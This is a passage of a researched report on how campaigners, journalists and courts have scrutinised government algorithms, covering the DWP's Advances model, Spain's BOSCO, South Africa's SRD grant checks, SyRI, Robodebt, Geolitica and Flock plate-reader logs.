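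A language model could speed up this kind of work. The DWP released the same impact assessment of the Advances model to three requesters and redacted much less of it for the last one. A language model could compare the versions, find each passage redacted in one but readable in another, and list every document that the released papers mention but nobody has obtained. This would also give agencies a stronger reason to worry about the mosaic effect, in which disclosures that are harmless separately reveal sensitive information when combined, since people with hostile aims could use the same method.

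### The DWP's own fairness analysis

The most important document from the requests was the DWP's February 2024 fairness analysis of the Advances model, which tested whether the working model treated groups of claimants differently. After completing it, the DWP refused two people who asked for this kind of assessment, but in August 2024 it gave someone else a partly redacted copy. The Guardian reported on the analysis that December.

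The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. An earlier test, run before the model's launch, had found some bias involving older claimants. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, said this was to be expected because fraudsters tend to say they are over 25 to get a higher payment.

Big Brother Watch also obtained internal documents. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*, the group said the Advances model scores almost a million claims a year and shows "consistent, statistically significant bias", and that tests of several pilot models also found gaps. With a million claims, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The size of the gap and which people it affects matter more to claimants, but Currie and Spring's account gives neither. The accounts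 also don't compare how often flags were right in each group, so a reader can't tell whether the model wrongly flags more people of certain nationalities or finds more errors among them.

The DWP told Computer Weekly that it has safeguards and that its staff make all decisions about entitlement and payment, looking at all the evidence. That doesn't resolve the concern about bias, because a flag can delay a payment that someone needs for rent or food, even if staff later approve the payment.

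The analysis still gave campaigners an admission in the DWP's own words. Because the DWP had all the data, its analysis was harder to dismiss as based on poor data than an outside estimate would be. Across seven years of requests in Currie and Spring's archive, it was the only test for bias that the DWP released.

### Two registers of government algorithms

Public registers are supposed to spare people much of the work of making records requests. British public bodies describe their algorithmic tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes the entries on a searchable website. The Public Law Project's Tracking Automated Government register lists known tools, including ones the government has not declared, and rates how much the public can find out about each.

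Neither is complete. mySociety's *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?*, published in July 2026 after a meeting of researchers, lawyers and journalists, reports that some relevant systems are missing from the government's site. Even a well-kept register would probably miss chatbots that staff use on their own initiative for drafting or transcription, which their employers may not know about either.

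The Public Law Project's register depends on what outsiders manage to discover, so readers can't tell from it how many tools remain unknown. In September 2025 it listed nine welfare tools, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The charity rated public information as low for six of them and medium for the other three.

Some people at the mySociety meeting thought plenty of information exists but is scattered across tenders, court cases and impact assessments. Currie and Spring want the DWP to publish its impact assessments and fairness tests on the government's site. That would at least give every requester the same version.

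### Spain's BOSCO program

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills. People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program on the ministry's website that is connected to tax and social security records. BOSCO shows whether the applicant qualifies, doesn't qualify, or can't be checked. The company has to follow the result, and someone who doesn't qualify gets no specific reason. In November 2024 Spain's data protection authority classed BOSCO as an automated decision under EU law. The Austrian jobseeker system had not been classed this way because advisers could override it.

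Civio's work on BOSCO began with complaints from people the program had turned down. The free software campaign group FSFE (2026) describes a woman whose application BOSCO rejected automatically. In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code, to check such accounts and look for other faults. When the ministry didn't reply in time, Civio complained to Spain's Transparency Council, which rules on access to public records. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which the council considered protected by copyright.

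The ministry supplied two documents, one describing what the program does and how, and the other listing typical applicants and the result each should get. That year Civio reported two errors. BOSCO was refusing the discount to widows who were entitled to it, and it was asking large families for a form of consent that the law didn't require. Civio knew of these errors without having seen any code, but it wanted the code to check for others, because a specification describes only what a program is meant to do.

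Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people who might qualify were getting the discount. The previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the software, the complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections. These figures don't show how many households BOSCO wrongly turned away.

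### Six years in court

Civio sued in June 2019 and lost twice. The first court ruled in December 2021 that BOSCO was only a tool and that an official body made the decision. It found that a rejected applicant could challenge that decision without seeing the code, and that the two documents already showed how the program worked. The judge added that when BOSCO can't check an application, the applicant is asked for more papers rather than refused. But the ministerial order governing the process, quoted in the Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), requires the company to reject such an application and explain why.

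The government also argued again that releasing the code would create a security risk. The Transparency Council had dismissed that argument in 2019 because the ministry had barely tried to support it, but in court the ministry produced a report by a senior official whose unit ran BOSCO. The report warned that attackers could study the code for zero-day flaws, which are flaws that a system's defenders don't yet know about. Attackers could then read or change data on applicants' income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes the flaws in any program more serious.

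In April 2024 the National Court accepted these arguments and ordered Civio to pay costs. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) called the ruling another setback for transparency. The Transparency Council had changed its mind about access to algorithms in other cases, and when Civio appealed to the Supreme Court, the council stopped defending its 2019 decision.

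### What the Supreme Court decided

On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It overturned the earlier decisions and ruled that people have a constitutional right to public information, which agencies can limit only for reasons listed in the law and only after weighing the harm of disclosure against the public interest.

The court agreed with the government that copyright protects BOSCO as a computer program. Civio had argued that the code turns the law into rules that decide each case, so it works like a regulation, and Spanish copyright doesn't cover regulations. Still, the court reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward authors and let them recover their investment, which matters much less when the state writes a program to carry out its own legal duties. It also found that the risk of misuse didn't justify secrecy, and suggested ways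 to reduce that risk, such as banning Civio from sharing the code or making it sign a confidentiality agreement.

On security, the Supreme Court couldn't reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some risk. It asked whether the risk justified a refusal, and gave several reasons why it didn't:

- The National Court had never weighed the risk against the public interest, as the law requires.
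- If disclosing code makes every program less safe, as the cryptologic centre argued, then accepting this as a reason for refusal would rule out access to all government software.
- The code contained no personal data about applicants.
- Publishing code can also make a program safer, because officials take more care and outsiders find flaws early. Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.
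- The government had not described the risks in enough detail, and they concerned only the electricity discount. Its own lawyers had called BOSCO merely auxiliary.

The court weighed those risks against the importance of a program that decides who gets help with their bills without giving reasons. An error in such a program recurs in every similar case. The court also rejected the first judge's view that the two documents were enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether BOSCO followed the law.

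Civio (2025) called the ruling "a giant step towards algorithmic transparency". A Spanish law article, *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), argues that it dismantles the old excuses based on copyright and national security. That overstates the ruling a little, because the Supreme Court kept the exceptions for copyright and public security (not national security) but required agencies to justify them in each case. It also said that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. BOSCO was an unusually good case for Civio because the state wrote the program itself and the rules it applies are published in law. A contractor that owns its software could make a stronger copyright claim.

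It isn't clear whether Civio has received the code. Its page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, says that the ruling grants access to the complete code. The page doesn't mention a handover and lists no events or court documents after the ruling.

### Would disclosure help fraudsters or hackers?

The DWP thinks that disclosure would let people learn what triggers a check and avoid it, while the Spanish ministry thought it would let attackers break into its computers. The first risk was small for BOSCO, since anyone can look up in the law who qualifies for the discount.

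According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty International replied to the DWP that risk models often rely on traits such as race or disability, which people can't change in order to cheat. The Rotterdam reporters made the same argument about age. This argument holds for some traits but not for facts that applicants declare themselves. In 2019 the DWP found people sharing advice on social media about how to get advances fraudulently, and fraudsters reportedly pretend to be over 25, so some may lie even about their age. Someone who knew how much each answer counted could pick the safest ones. The DWP therefore has a reasonable case for keeping the exact variables and weights private.

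That argument doesn't cover most of what the DWP withheld. A fraudster gains almost nothing from learning how often the model is wrong, how much it cost or who built it. Results by age group might help slightly, but a fraudster who responded by claiming to be under 25 would get a smaller payment. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the DWP also refused to name the coding languages it used, and now withholds information it once disclosed. The DWP gave some people documents it had refused to others, which makes it hard to believe that officials carefully judged the harm each time.

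The hacking objection is more serious than the Supreme Court's reasoning suggests. The Covid app is a weak comparison because BOSCO connects to tax and social security records. AI models that are good at finding flaws in code would also help an attacker who had a copy. But the ministry can use the same models and has had the code since 2017, so it could look for flaws before releasing it. Giving the code only to Civio, under a confidentiality agreement, would reduce the risk further, but then others couldn't check Civio's findings.

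One compromise for the British models would be to keep the variables private but publish how often flags were right and wrong in each group, with random noise added as in Zaccour and colleagues' simulations.

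## Court challenges to automated welfare decisions

Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio a right to see BOSCO's code but did not change the result of anyone's application. Other groups have asked courts to overturn automated welfare decisions or the rules behind them. One of the largest of these cases, still under way in South Africa, concerns the Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8 million adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income.

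### How South Africa vets applicants

The South African government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the Covid lockdown, when officials could not meet applicants face to face. People applied through a website, a phone menu or WhatsApp, and since April 2022 the rules have allowed only electronic applications. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs two automated checks on each applicant every month.

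One check searches government databases, including the government payroll, tax records, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme, for signs of income or other support. Many of the records are out of date. Brenton van Vrede, a SASSA manager, told the investigative group Open Secrets that tax data could be 18 months behind and that employers did not always update the unemployment records. "A lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded," he said, according to May (2026) in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*.

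SASSA added the other check, a bank test, to make up for the bad records. It sends the banks a list of applicants, and each bank reports whether all the money that came into a person's account that month added up to more than R624, the official food poverty line in 2021. The line has since risen to R855, but the limit has stayed the same. If the two checks disagree, SASSA uses the bank test's result.

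The program can add up an applicant's deposits correctly and still mismeasure their income, although Van Vrede considered errors unlikely because it only has to add. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, lost her grant in January 2023 because the bank test found additional income. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. When SASSA first tested applicants against bank records, it declined about 1.9 million people who had been getting the grant, then agreed to reconsider them, according to the South African Government's *SASSA Plan Reduces SRD Grant Rejection Rates*.

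Researchers at the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that is also one of the challengers in the court case, surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. They describe the results in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025). Another source of income was SASSA's stated reason for 71% of the rejections, but going by what people told the researchers, only 24% of the sample had income above the limit. The people who had failed the bank test described where the money came from:

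| Money that came into the account | Transfers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-off help, possibly from within the household | 68 | 30% |
| Money held for someone else | 51 | 22% |
| Other one-off help | 41 | 18% |
| Pay for work | 31 | 13% |
| Everything else, such as gifts, child maintenance and loans | 39 | 17% |

One respondent's mother sewed clothes for members of her church and sometimes used the respondent's bank account to collect the payments. The survey shows that the bank test can count other people's money as an applicant's income. It can't show how often the test is wrong overall, because the responses were self-reported and the survey left out everyone who had received the grant without trouble.

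Automation also gets blamed for effects that have other causes. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) blames the digital application process for the fall in successful applicants to 5.6 million in 2022. But the April 2022 rules that made this process compulsory also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Black Sash, a human rights organisation, sued over the cut, and the government settled by raising the limit to R624. By March 2023, approvals were back up to 8.3 million, although applications were still online only.

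### Why appeals did not correct the errors

A rejected applicant can appeal to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. Until the court case, the appeal repeated the same bank and database checks, and the rules barred evidence that was not in the original application, so Sibya could not submit proof of what the R1,000 was for.

Fewer than 1% of appeals succeeded from July to October 2022, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023). None of the more than one million appeals each month against a finding of too much income succeeded. Over a later full year, the government approved roughly 112,000 of some 10 million appeals, according to the George Herald (2024). John Mokoele, who directs these appeals at the Department of Social Development, saw this as a sign of better data checks. He told The Citizen that most people now realise appealing "may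 not yield positive results".

A refusal rate of 99% does not prove that the first decisions were wrong, because people can appeal every month for free and many of them may be over the limit. It doesn't support Mokoele's reading either, because running the same check on the same data will nearly always give the same answer, right or wrong. Even a well-argued AI-written appeal would not help here, since the tribunal could not consider any new facts in it.

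### The suit and its evidence

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, a movement of grant recipients, sued the Minister of Social Development and SASSA in July 2023. They could build their case without the source code or access to applicants' data because the regulations set out the two checks, the income limit and the ban on new evidence. They added government statistics, earlier research and sworn statements from 79 people whom the system had excluded.

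The challengers' best figure came from a 2021 report by SALDRU, a research unit at the University of Cape Town, and a team at the National Treasury. It estimated that outdated unemployment data led SASSA to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. At the 2026 appeal hearing, the challengers' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said that as many as 33% of applicants were wrongly excluded (Roberts, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). The 2021 estimate, however, is a share of eligible people, a smaller group than all applicants, and it covers errors from the databases, not the bank test. Nobody outside the government has a current error rate for the whole system.

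The state did not answer the 79 statements. It accepted that the databases were unreliable and that the appeal rule was too narrow. It defended the bank test as the most reliable proof of income available and said that without it, people who didn't need the grant would get it. It also said that counting only regular income could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost, and that applicants without smartphones could borrow one from a relative or their chief.

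### What the High Court decided

On 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the challengers. He agreed that the state needs safeguards against fraud when it pays out public money on this scale, but found that these safeguards served to save money by keeping eligible people out. The government had budgeted for 10.5 million people although it knew that about 18.3 million qualified. SASSA had called the bank test a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. He held that the bank test breached the constitutional rights to equality and to social assistance, and that the database check was unreasonable and unfair. Part of the equality problem was that people could apply in person for every other grant but not for this one.

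His orders covered most of what the challengers had asked for:

- SASSA must take applications at its offices as well as online.
- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive.
- The rules that authorise the database checks and the bank test are invalid.
- People may submit new evidence when they appeal.
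- SASSA may not withhold approved grants because the year's budget has run out. It must also give the court a plan for ending late and missing payments, which affected 10% to 15% of approved applicants each month.
- The minister must plan to raise both the grant and the income limit, taking prices and poverty lines into account.

The state had asked for about two years to comply. Twala allowed four months for the plans, because many of the people waiting did not know where their next meal would come from. He left the amount of any increase to the government. (May's article wrongly says that he raised the grant to R624, which is the income limit.)

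The judgment's weakness is that it struck down both checks without indicating how SASSA should verify income instead. The challengers had proposed a narrower alternative order requiring SASSA to ignore the bank results until it satisfied the court that it had fixed four listed faults, such as counting money twice when it moved between household members. That order would have given officials clearer instructions and might have been easier to defend on appeal.

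### The government's appeal

Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, and the appeal suspended his orders. That September, Black Sash was still hearing from people whom SASSA had refused because of inaccurate bank and unemployment records, according to Daily Maverick (2025).

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer said that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion. Brickhill replied that the Treasury had costed the most expensive version of the changes. He said that the 2024 increase of R20 a month had cost about R2 billion, and that the challengers wanted steps of roughly that size.

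Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and its parent department, warned of "administrative paralysis" if staff had to process some 15 million people by hand. The judges seemed unconvinced about online-only applications, and one of them, Pieter Meyer, asked why SASSA's offices couldn't help people who can't afford a phone. Brickhill pointed out that the order would only add an option for the minority who can't apply online. His point addresses the application rule but not the checks, and Van Eeden's warning that payments would stop while SASSA redesigned the checks is harder to dismiss.

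At this stage, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that the court admitted as an independent adviser, also argued that the constitution requires individual reasons that people can understand. "A bare rejection delivered online does not meet the constitutional floor," its lawyer said. South Africa's data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone but does not expressly grant a right to an explanation, and the High Court had not relied on that law.

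On 25 November 2026 the department told Parliament that it could not finish its policy for a permanent basic income until the judges ruled, as Damons reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). The government has extended the existing grant to March 2028. Meanwhile the checks have spread to grants for children, disabled people and pensioners. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice accuses the Treasury of using budget conditions to push for this expansion. Contracts that Open Secrets obtained show that six banks are to test recipients of these grants every six months until July 2027.

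### SyRI in the Netherlands

Officials in Amsterdam had the Dutch system SyRI in mind when they designed Smart Check. SyRI let public bodies pool records on the residents of a chosen area, including their taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and flag people who might be committing fraud. A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They had the text of the law that authorised SyRI and knew some of the neighbourhoods where the government had used it, but they never saw the risk model, which the state refused to disclose because people might adapt their behaviour.

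The District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020 that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention requires a state that intrudes on private life to show that it has struck a fair balance. The court found that it couldn't check this because the state kept secret how SyRI flagged people, both from the judges and from the people concerned. It also noted that the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination that nobody could rule out. The court declared that the law had no binding effect, less than two years after the suit began, and the state did not appeal. But the ruling did not forbid fraud models in general. Rotterdam's model, which did not depend on the SyRI law, went on scoring people until 2021.

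### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, should get. Instead, nurses filled in a questionnaire and a formula calculated the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in state court in January 2017, when it knew little more than that its clients had lost care and nobody could explain why. The details came out in court, where the academic behind the formula testified. The software mishandled diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours. In May 2018 the judge ruled against the state on procedural grounds, because it had not properly notified the public before adopting the formula. The judge also blocked an emergency rule meant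 to bring the formula back, and the state moved to a different method in 2019.

In 2011 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities and at first claimed that the formula it used to set them was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012 and won a court order to disclose the formula. It was a spreadsheet, and the group's experts found that the state had built it from flawed records after throwing out about two-thirds of the data. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the state's notices gave people too little information to contest them, which breached their right to due process. A settlement that the court approved in 2017 required the state to design a replacement, which took years more.

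### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared what benefit claimants had declared with their annual pay in tax records. Where it had no better information, it spread that pay evenly over the year, although benefit rules go by what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed unemployment benefit for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those on benefit, and so to owe money back.

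From 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Australian government's own appeals tribunal, ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his decisions, but they were not binding on it, and it kept using the method. When a claimant brought a case in the Federal Court in early 2019, the government recalculated her debt to zero, which left the judge with little to decide. Another claimant, Deanna Amato, got the government to concede in November 2019 that her debt had no legal basis. Fraser and Stardust (2025) report in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* that the government later settled a class action by agreeing to repay over A$751 million and withdraw more than A$1 billion in debts. They point out that a settlement does not create binding precedent. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

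### Is secrecy enough to win?

Some campaigners conclude from SyRI that a lawsuit can succeed without proof of bias when secrecy is itself unlawful. The rulings support the point about bias. None of these courts needed proof that a system treated women, migrants or any other protected group worse, and none of the challengers had to run a statistical audit like the one that took reporters in Rotterdam years to set up.

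Secrecy was the deciding issue only in the SyRI case. In Idaho, the argument rested equally on secrecy, since people could not contest a budget that nobody explained, and on the formula being bad. Arkansas lost because it had kept the public out of its rule-making, and would have lost even with a perfect formula. The challengers to Robodebt and the South African grant won because they could see exactly what the systems did, and it was plainly wrong.

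The outcome in SyRI also depended on the burden of proof. Under the privacy right, the state had to justify its system, and it could not do so while keeping the model secret. Where the claimant has the burden of proof, secrecy can protect the agency, as it did in the first ruling on BOSCO. Well-known victories are also a poor guide to a claimant's chances, because they leave out people who lost without publicity or never found a lawyer.

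Winning a case over a system's secrecy may not help the people affected much, because the agency can comply by explaining its decisions and then carry on. Sibya had already been told that the bank test had found additional income. A fuller letter naming the R1,000 would have been clearer, but she would still have lost the grant. She needed the rule about income to change, or at least a chance to show what the money was for. Secrecy is a strong ground for stopping a system that nobody can check, as happened with SyRI, but it is much less likely to get a particular person paid.

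### Experts, standing and delay

Expert time was scarce in Arkansas and scarcest in Idaho, where specialists had to work out what was wrong with a formula and the data behind it. AI would now shorten that work considerably, since a coding agent could rebuild a spreadsheet formula and test it on thousands of invented claimants in an afternoon. Lawyers would still have to force the state to hand over the formula, and a court would want a witness it could question about the results.

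The other three cases needed lawyers far more than statisticians. Standing, the right to bring a case, mattered most in Australia. Fraser and Stardust spoke to lawyers and campaigners there, and list standing among the obstacles to public interest suits, along with the risk of having to pay the government's legal costs. An individual claimant always has standing, but the government can end that person's case by cancelling the debt, as it did in early 2019. South African and Dutch law let organisations sue on behalf of the public, so this tactic would not work there.

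In South Africa, the challengers won in 18 months, faster than the Idaho lawyers and slightly faster than the SyRI coalition. But more than three years after they filed their case, SASSA still runs the same checks, because an appeal suspends the judgment. Each month of delay saves the government money and costs wrongly refused applicants R370, which they may never get back because none of the High Court's orders requires SASSA to make back payments to them.

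## Predictive policing and licence-plate readers in the United States

American police departments often buy their software from private companies, and outsiders seldom get to see the model, whereas the challengers in The Hague and Pretoria could read the laws behind the systems they contested. Some auditors have therefore studied the records the software produces in daily use. The Markup, an American newsroom, compared a crime-prediction program's forecasts with the crimes that people later reported. Other journalists and campaign groups collected the logs of police searches in a national network of plate-reading cameras.

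### Testing crime predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold police departments a program that used past crime reports to predict the small areas where certain crimes would occur during each shift. In January 2021 reporters downloaded nearly three years of its predictions for dozens of cities from an unprotected server linked from the Los Angeles police website. That year they reported that the program disproportionately directed patrols to low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across 38 places.

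The reporters couldn't yet say whether the predictions were right. Geolitica claimed that a patrol prevents the predicted crime, so when an officer visited and nothing happened, the prediction might have been wrong or the visit might have deterred the crime. A fair test needs predictions for places that nobody patrolled. The reporters asked all 38 departments for records of officers' visits, and only Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough.

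The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how reporters tested Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield. The company made 23,760 from 25 February to 18 December 2018, about 80 a day. Each gave a type of crime, a shift of just over 11 hours and a box about 500 feet square. The reporters dropped the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box during the shift. They counted a prediction as a hit if police had a report of that type of crime inside the box during the shift. Because the company's boxes were often off-centre and police addresses can be imprecise, the reporters enlarged every box to 600 feet square, which could only add hits. They also placed hundreds of addresses on the map by hand after finding that Google's service had misplaced some by thousands of feet.

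| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Predictions that were hits (precision) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that a prediction matched (recall) | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

In total, fewer than 100 predictions, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The program correctly predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered. When the reporters counted a report of any crime as a match, 18% of the predictions had one.

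The Markup concluded that the program did slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map, but The Markup's method includes no random baseline. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 boxes of the enlarged size. By a rough estimate, scattering the 5,722 robbery and assault predictions at random over those boxes and shifts would have produced about 3 hits, while the program got 32. For burglary, random predictions would have produced about 4 hits, and the program matched 8 burglaries. The darts comparison is therefore fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

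Random boxes are a weak baseline, though, because crime clusters. A Seattle study that The Markup cites found half of all reported crime on 4.5% of the city's blocks, so anyone who went to those blocks would do about 11 times better than chance. Geolitica did about that well in its better category. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. Comparing the software with an ordinary map of earlier crimes would settle the matter. The Markup has published its code and data, so someone could do this by mapping crimes from the first months of 2018 and using the map to predict the later ones.

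The test could use only reported crimes, and fewer than half of violent crimes in the United States are reported to the police. Plainfield also recorded only the most serious offence in each incident, so a burglary that ended in a killing would appear as a murder. Neither problem is likely to explain a precision of 0.6%, and Geolitica trained its program on the same kind of reports.

The possible effect of patrols limits the result more. The test was possible because Plainfield police hardly used the program, and officials said that even the 129 recorded visits were coincidences. Including those visits barely changed the results. But in a city whose officers did follow the predictions, a correct prediction that prevented a crime would look the same as a wrong one, and the Plainfield data can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

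The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police on Geolitica's software: "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." He added that the money might have been better spent on the department's mentoring scheme. The contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. Geolitica's website still carried praise from a retired Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot, but Guarino didn't recognise the incident. None of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction.

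Geolitica didn't respond to the findings. It was about to close, and a larger police technology company, SoundThinking, had hired its engineers. SoundThinking said it hadn't bought the code that made the predictions. The audit came five years after the predictions it tested, and by then it was too late to change the product.

### What a plate-reader log contains

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, has more than 120,000 plate-reading cameras across the United States, according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). Its software reads the plate of every passing car and records the make, colour and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker. Police can search these records by plate or description, often across the whole country, without a warrant. They can also ask for an alert when a car on a watch list drives by.

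Every search adds a line to an audit log. *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects and publishes these logs, lists fields including the officer's name, the agency, the number of cameras searched, the period covered, the plate or vehicle description, the officer's reason, a case number and the time of the search. In May 2025, a sheriff's office in Texas gave the reason for one search as "had an abortion, search for female".

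The log records who used the network and the reason they gave, but not what the search found, so it can't be used to check how accurately the cameras read plates. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, gives a rate of fewer than 9 errors per million alerts in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026), but that counts only errors that people reported.

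Each agency can download one log of its own officers' searches and another of other agencies' searches of its cameras. When an officer runs a nationwide search, it is supposed to appear in the second log of every agency whose cameras it covered. A single town's log can therefore reveal searches by thousands of departments, including those that refuse every records request.

### What the logs revealed

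The first big release came from Danville, a small Illinois city. Researchers who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation had sent similar records requests to several police departments, and they gave Danville's files to the technology news site 404 Media. The site's May 2025 article *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal immigration agents or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration", "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) and "ICE WARRANT". ICE had no contract with Flock, and Illinois law forbids using plate-reader data for immigration enforcement.

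Other newsrooms then analysed the same files, including Suncoast Searchlight in Florida, which describes its method in *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025). It merged the logs, removed duplicate lines, kept only searches by Florida agencies and looked for six terms, including "border patrol", "ice" and "immigration". It had to exclude words like "police", which contains "ice". A data journalist from outside the newsroom then repeated the analysis. The Florida Highway Patrol had used the terms far more than other agencies in the state, especially during a crackdown that April.

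The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collected a larger set of records through its own requests, covering more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It looked for searches whose stated reasons mentioned protests and matched them with the dates and places of demonstrations. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of such searches. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38. In Beaumont, Texas, officers ran six searches about two vehicles across 1,774 camera networks on the day of a "No Kings" march against the Trump administration, giving the march as the reason. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have searched for any red vehicle seen during a certain period.

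Some protest searches had an ordinary police purpose. One officer in Wichita, Kansas, logged 22 searches about a tip that somebody meant to harm protesters, and EFF accepts that others may have followed real crimes. The logs prove that police used the network for protest-related searches and identify the agencies that did. These hundreds of searches are a tiny share of 12 million and don't show that the practice was common. The logs can't rule that out, because about 20% of the reasons were as vague as "investigation" or "suspect".

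In May 2026, EFF reported on routine uses of licence-plate searches. School police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, over half of all their searches between January 2025 and March 2026. The district defended the practice, saying that its schools were highly sought after and that it had continuing trouble with false addresses. EFF also found that officers at 26 agencies had run searches because of noise complaints.

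Researchers can also compare the logs with an agency's settings. *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (UWCHR, 2025), describes records requests to 48 police agencies in Washington state, 35 of which had supplied records. At least eight had chosen to share their cameras with the Border Patrol. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten departments whose settings showed no such choice. These departments may have ticked a box for nationwide sharing without realising what it allowed, but the records don't show whether they did. After reporters in Colorado found the same thing, Flock admitted to a pilot program with the Border Patrol and said that it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information".

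These logs have an advantage as evidence over the statistical audits in Rotterdam and Sweden. The officer typed the reason at the time, before any dispute, so a department can hardly call it an outsider's estimate and can only explain it. When EFF asked about a search logged as an employment background check, the police chief in Davidson, North Carolina, called the entry a "poor choice of words" and said the officer was looking into a possible breach of a protective order that had come up during the check.

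The logs are much less reliable for counting searches. In *Secret Searches*, van Pelt, who runs Have I Been Flocked, reports that his collection held 1.9 million different records of very large searches for June 2025, while the biggest single file for that month held about 383,000. Either no agency's log is complete or different logs describe the same search differently, and he thinks both are true. If one agency shortens "investigation" to "inv" before releasing its file, his system counts the search twice.

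### Sorting the reasons with a language model

None of these groups describes using a language model to sort the reasons. Such a model would suit the job in some ways, since it can recognise misspellings, abbreviations and phrases that nobody thought to put on a keyword list. Reporters already use language models to classify other short texts. *Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy* (2026), from the American journalists' association Investigative Reporters and Editors, describes a newspaper that used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find the posts about race among 65,918 that Elon Musk had written or shared. The model was 93% accurate on 400 posts that a person also classified by hand.

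That accuracy would be far too low for plate searches, because the relevant ones are so rare. In the Danville files, about 1 search in 1,000 concerned immigration. If the same share held in EFF's 12 million searches, about 12,000 would concern immigration. A model that was right 93% of the time on both kinds of search would find about 11,200 of them and wrongly flag about 839,000 others, so just over 1% of the flagged searches would concern immigration. The hand check would not reveal the problem either, since a random sample of 400 searches would probably contain no immigration searches.

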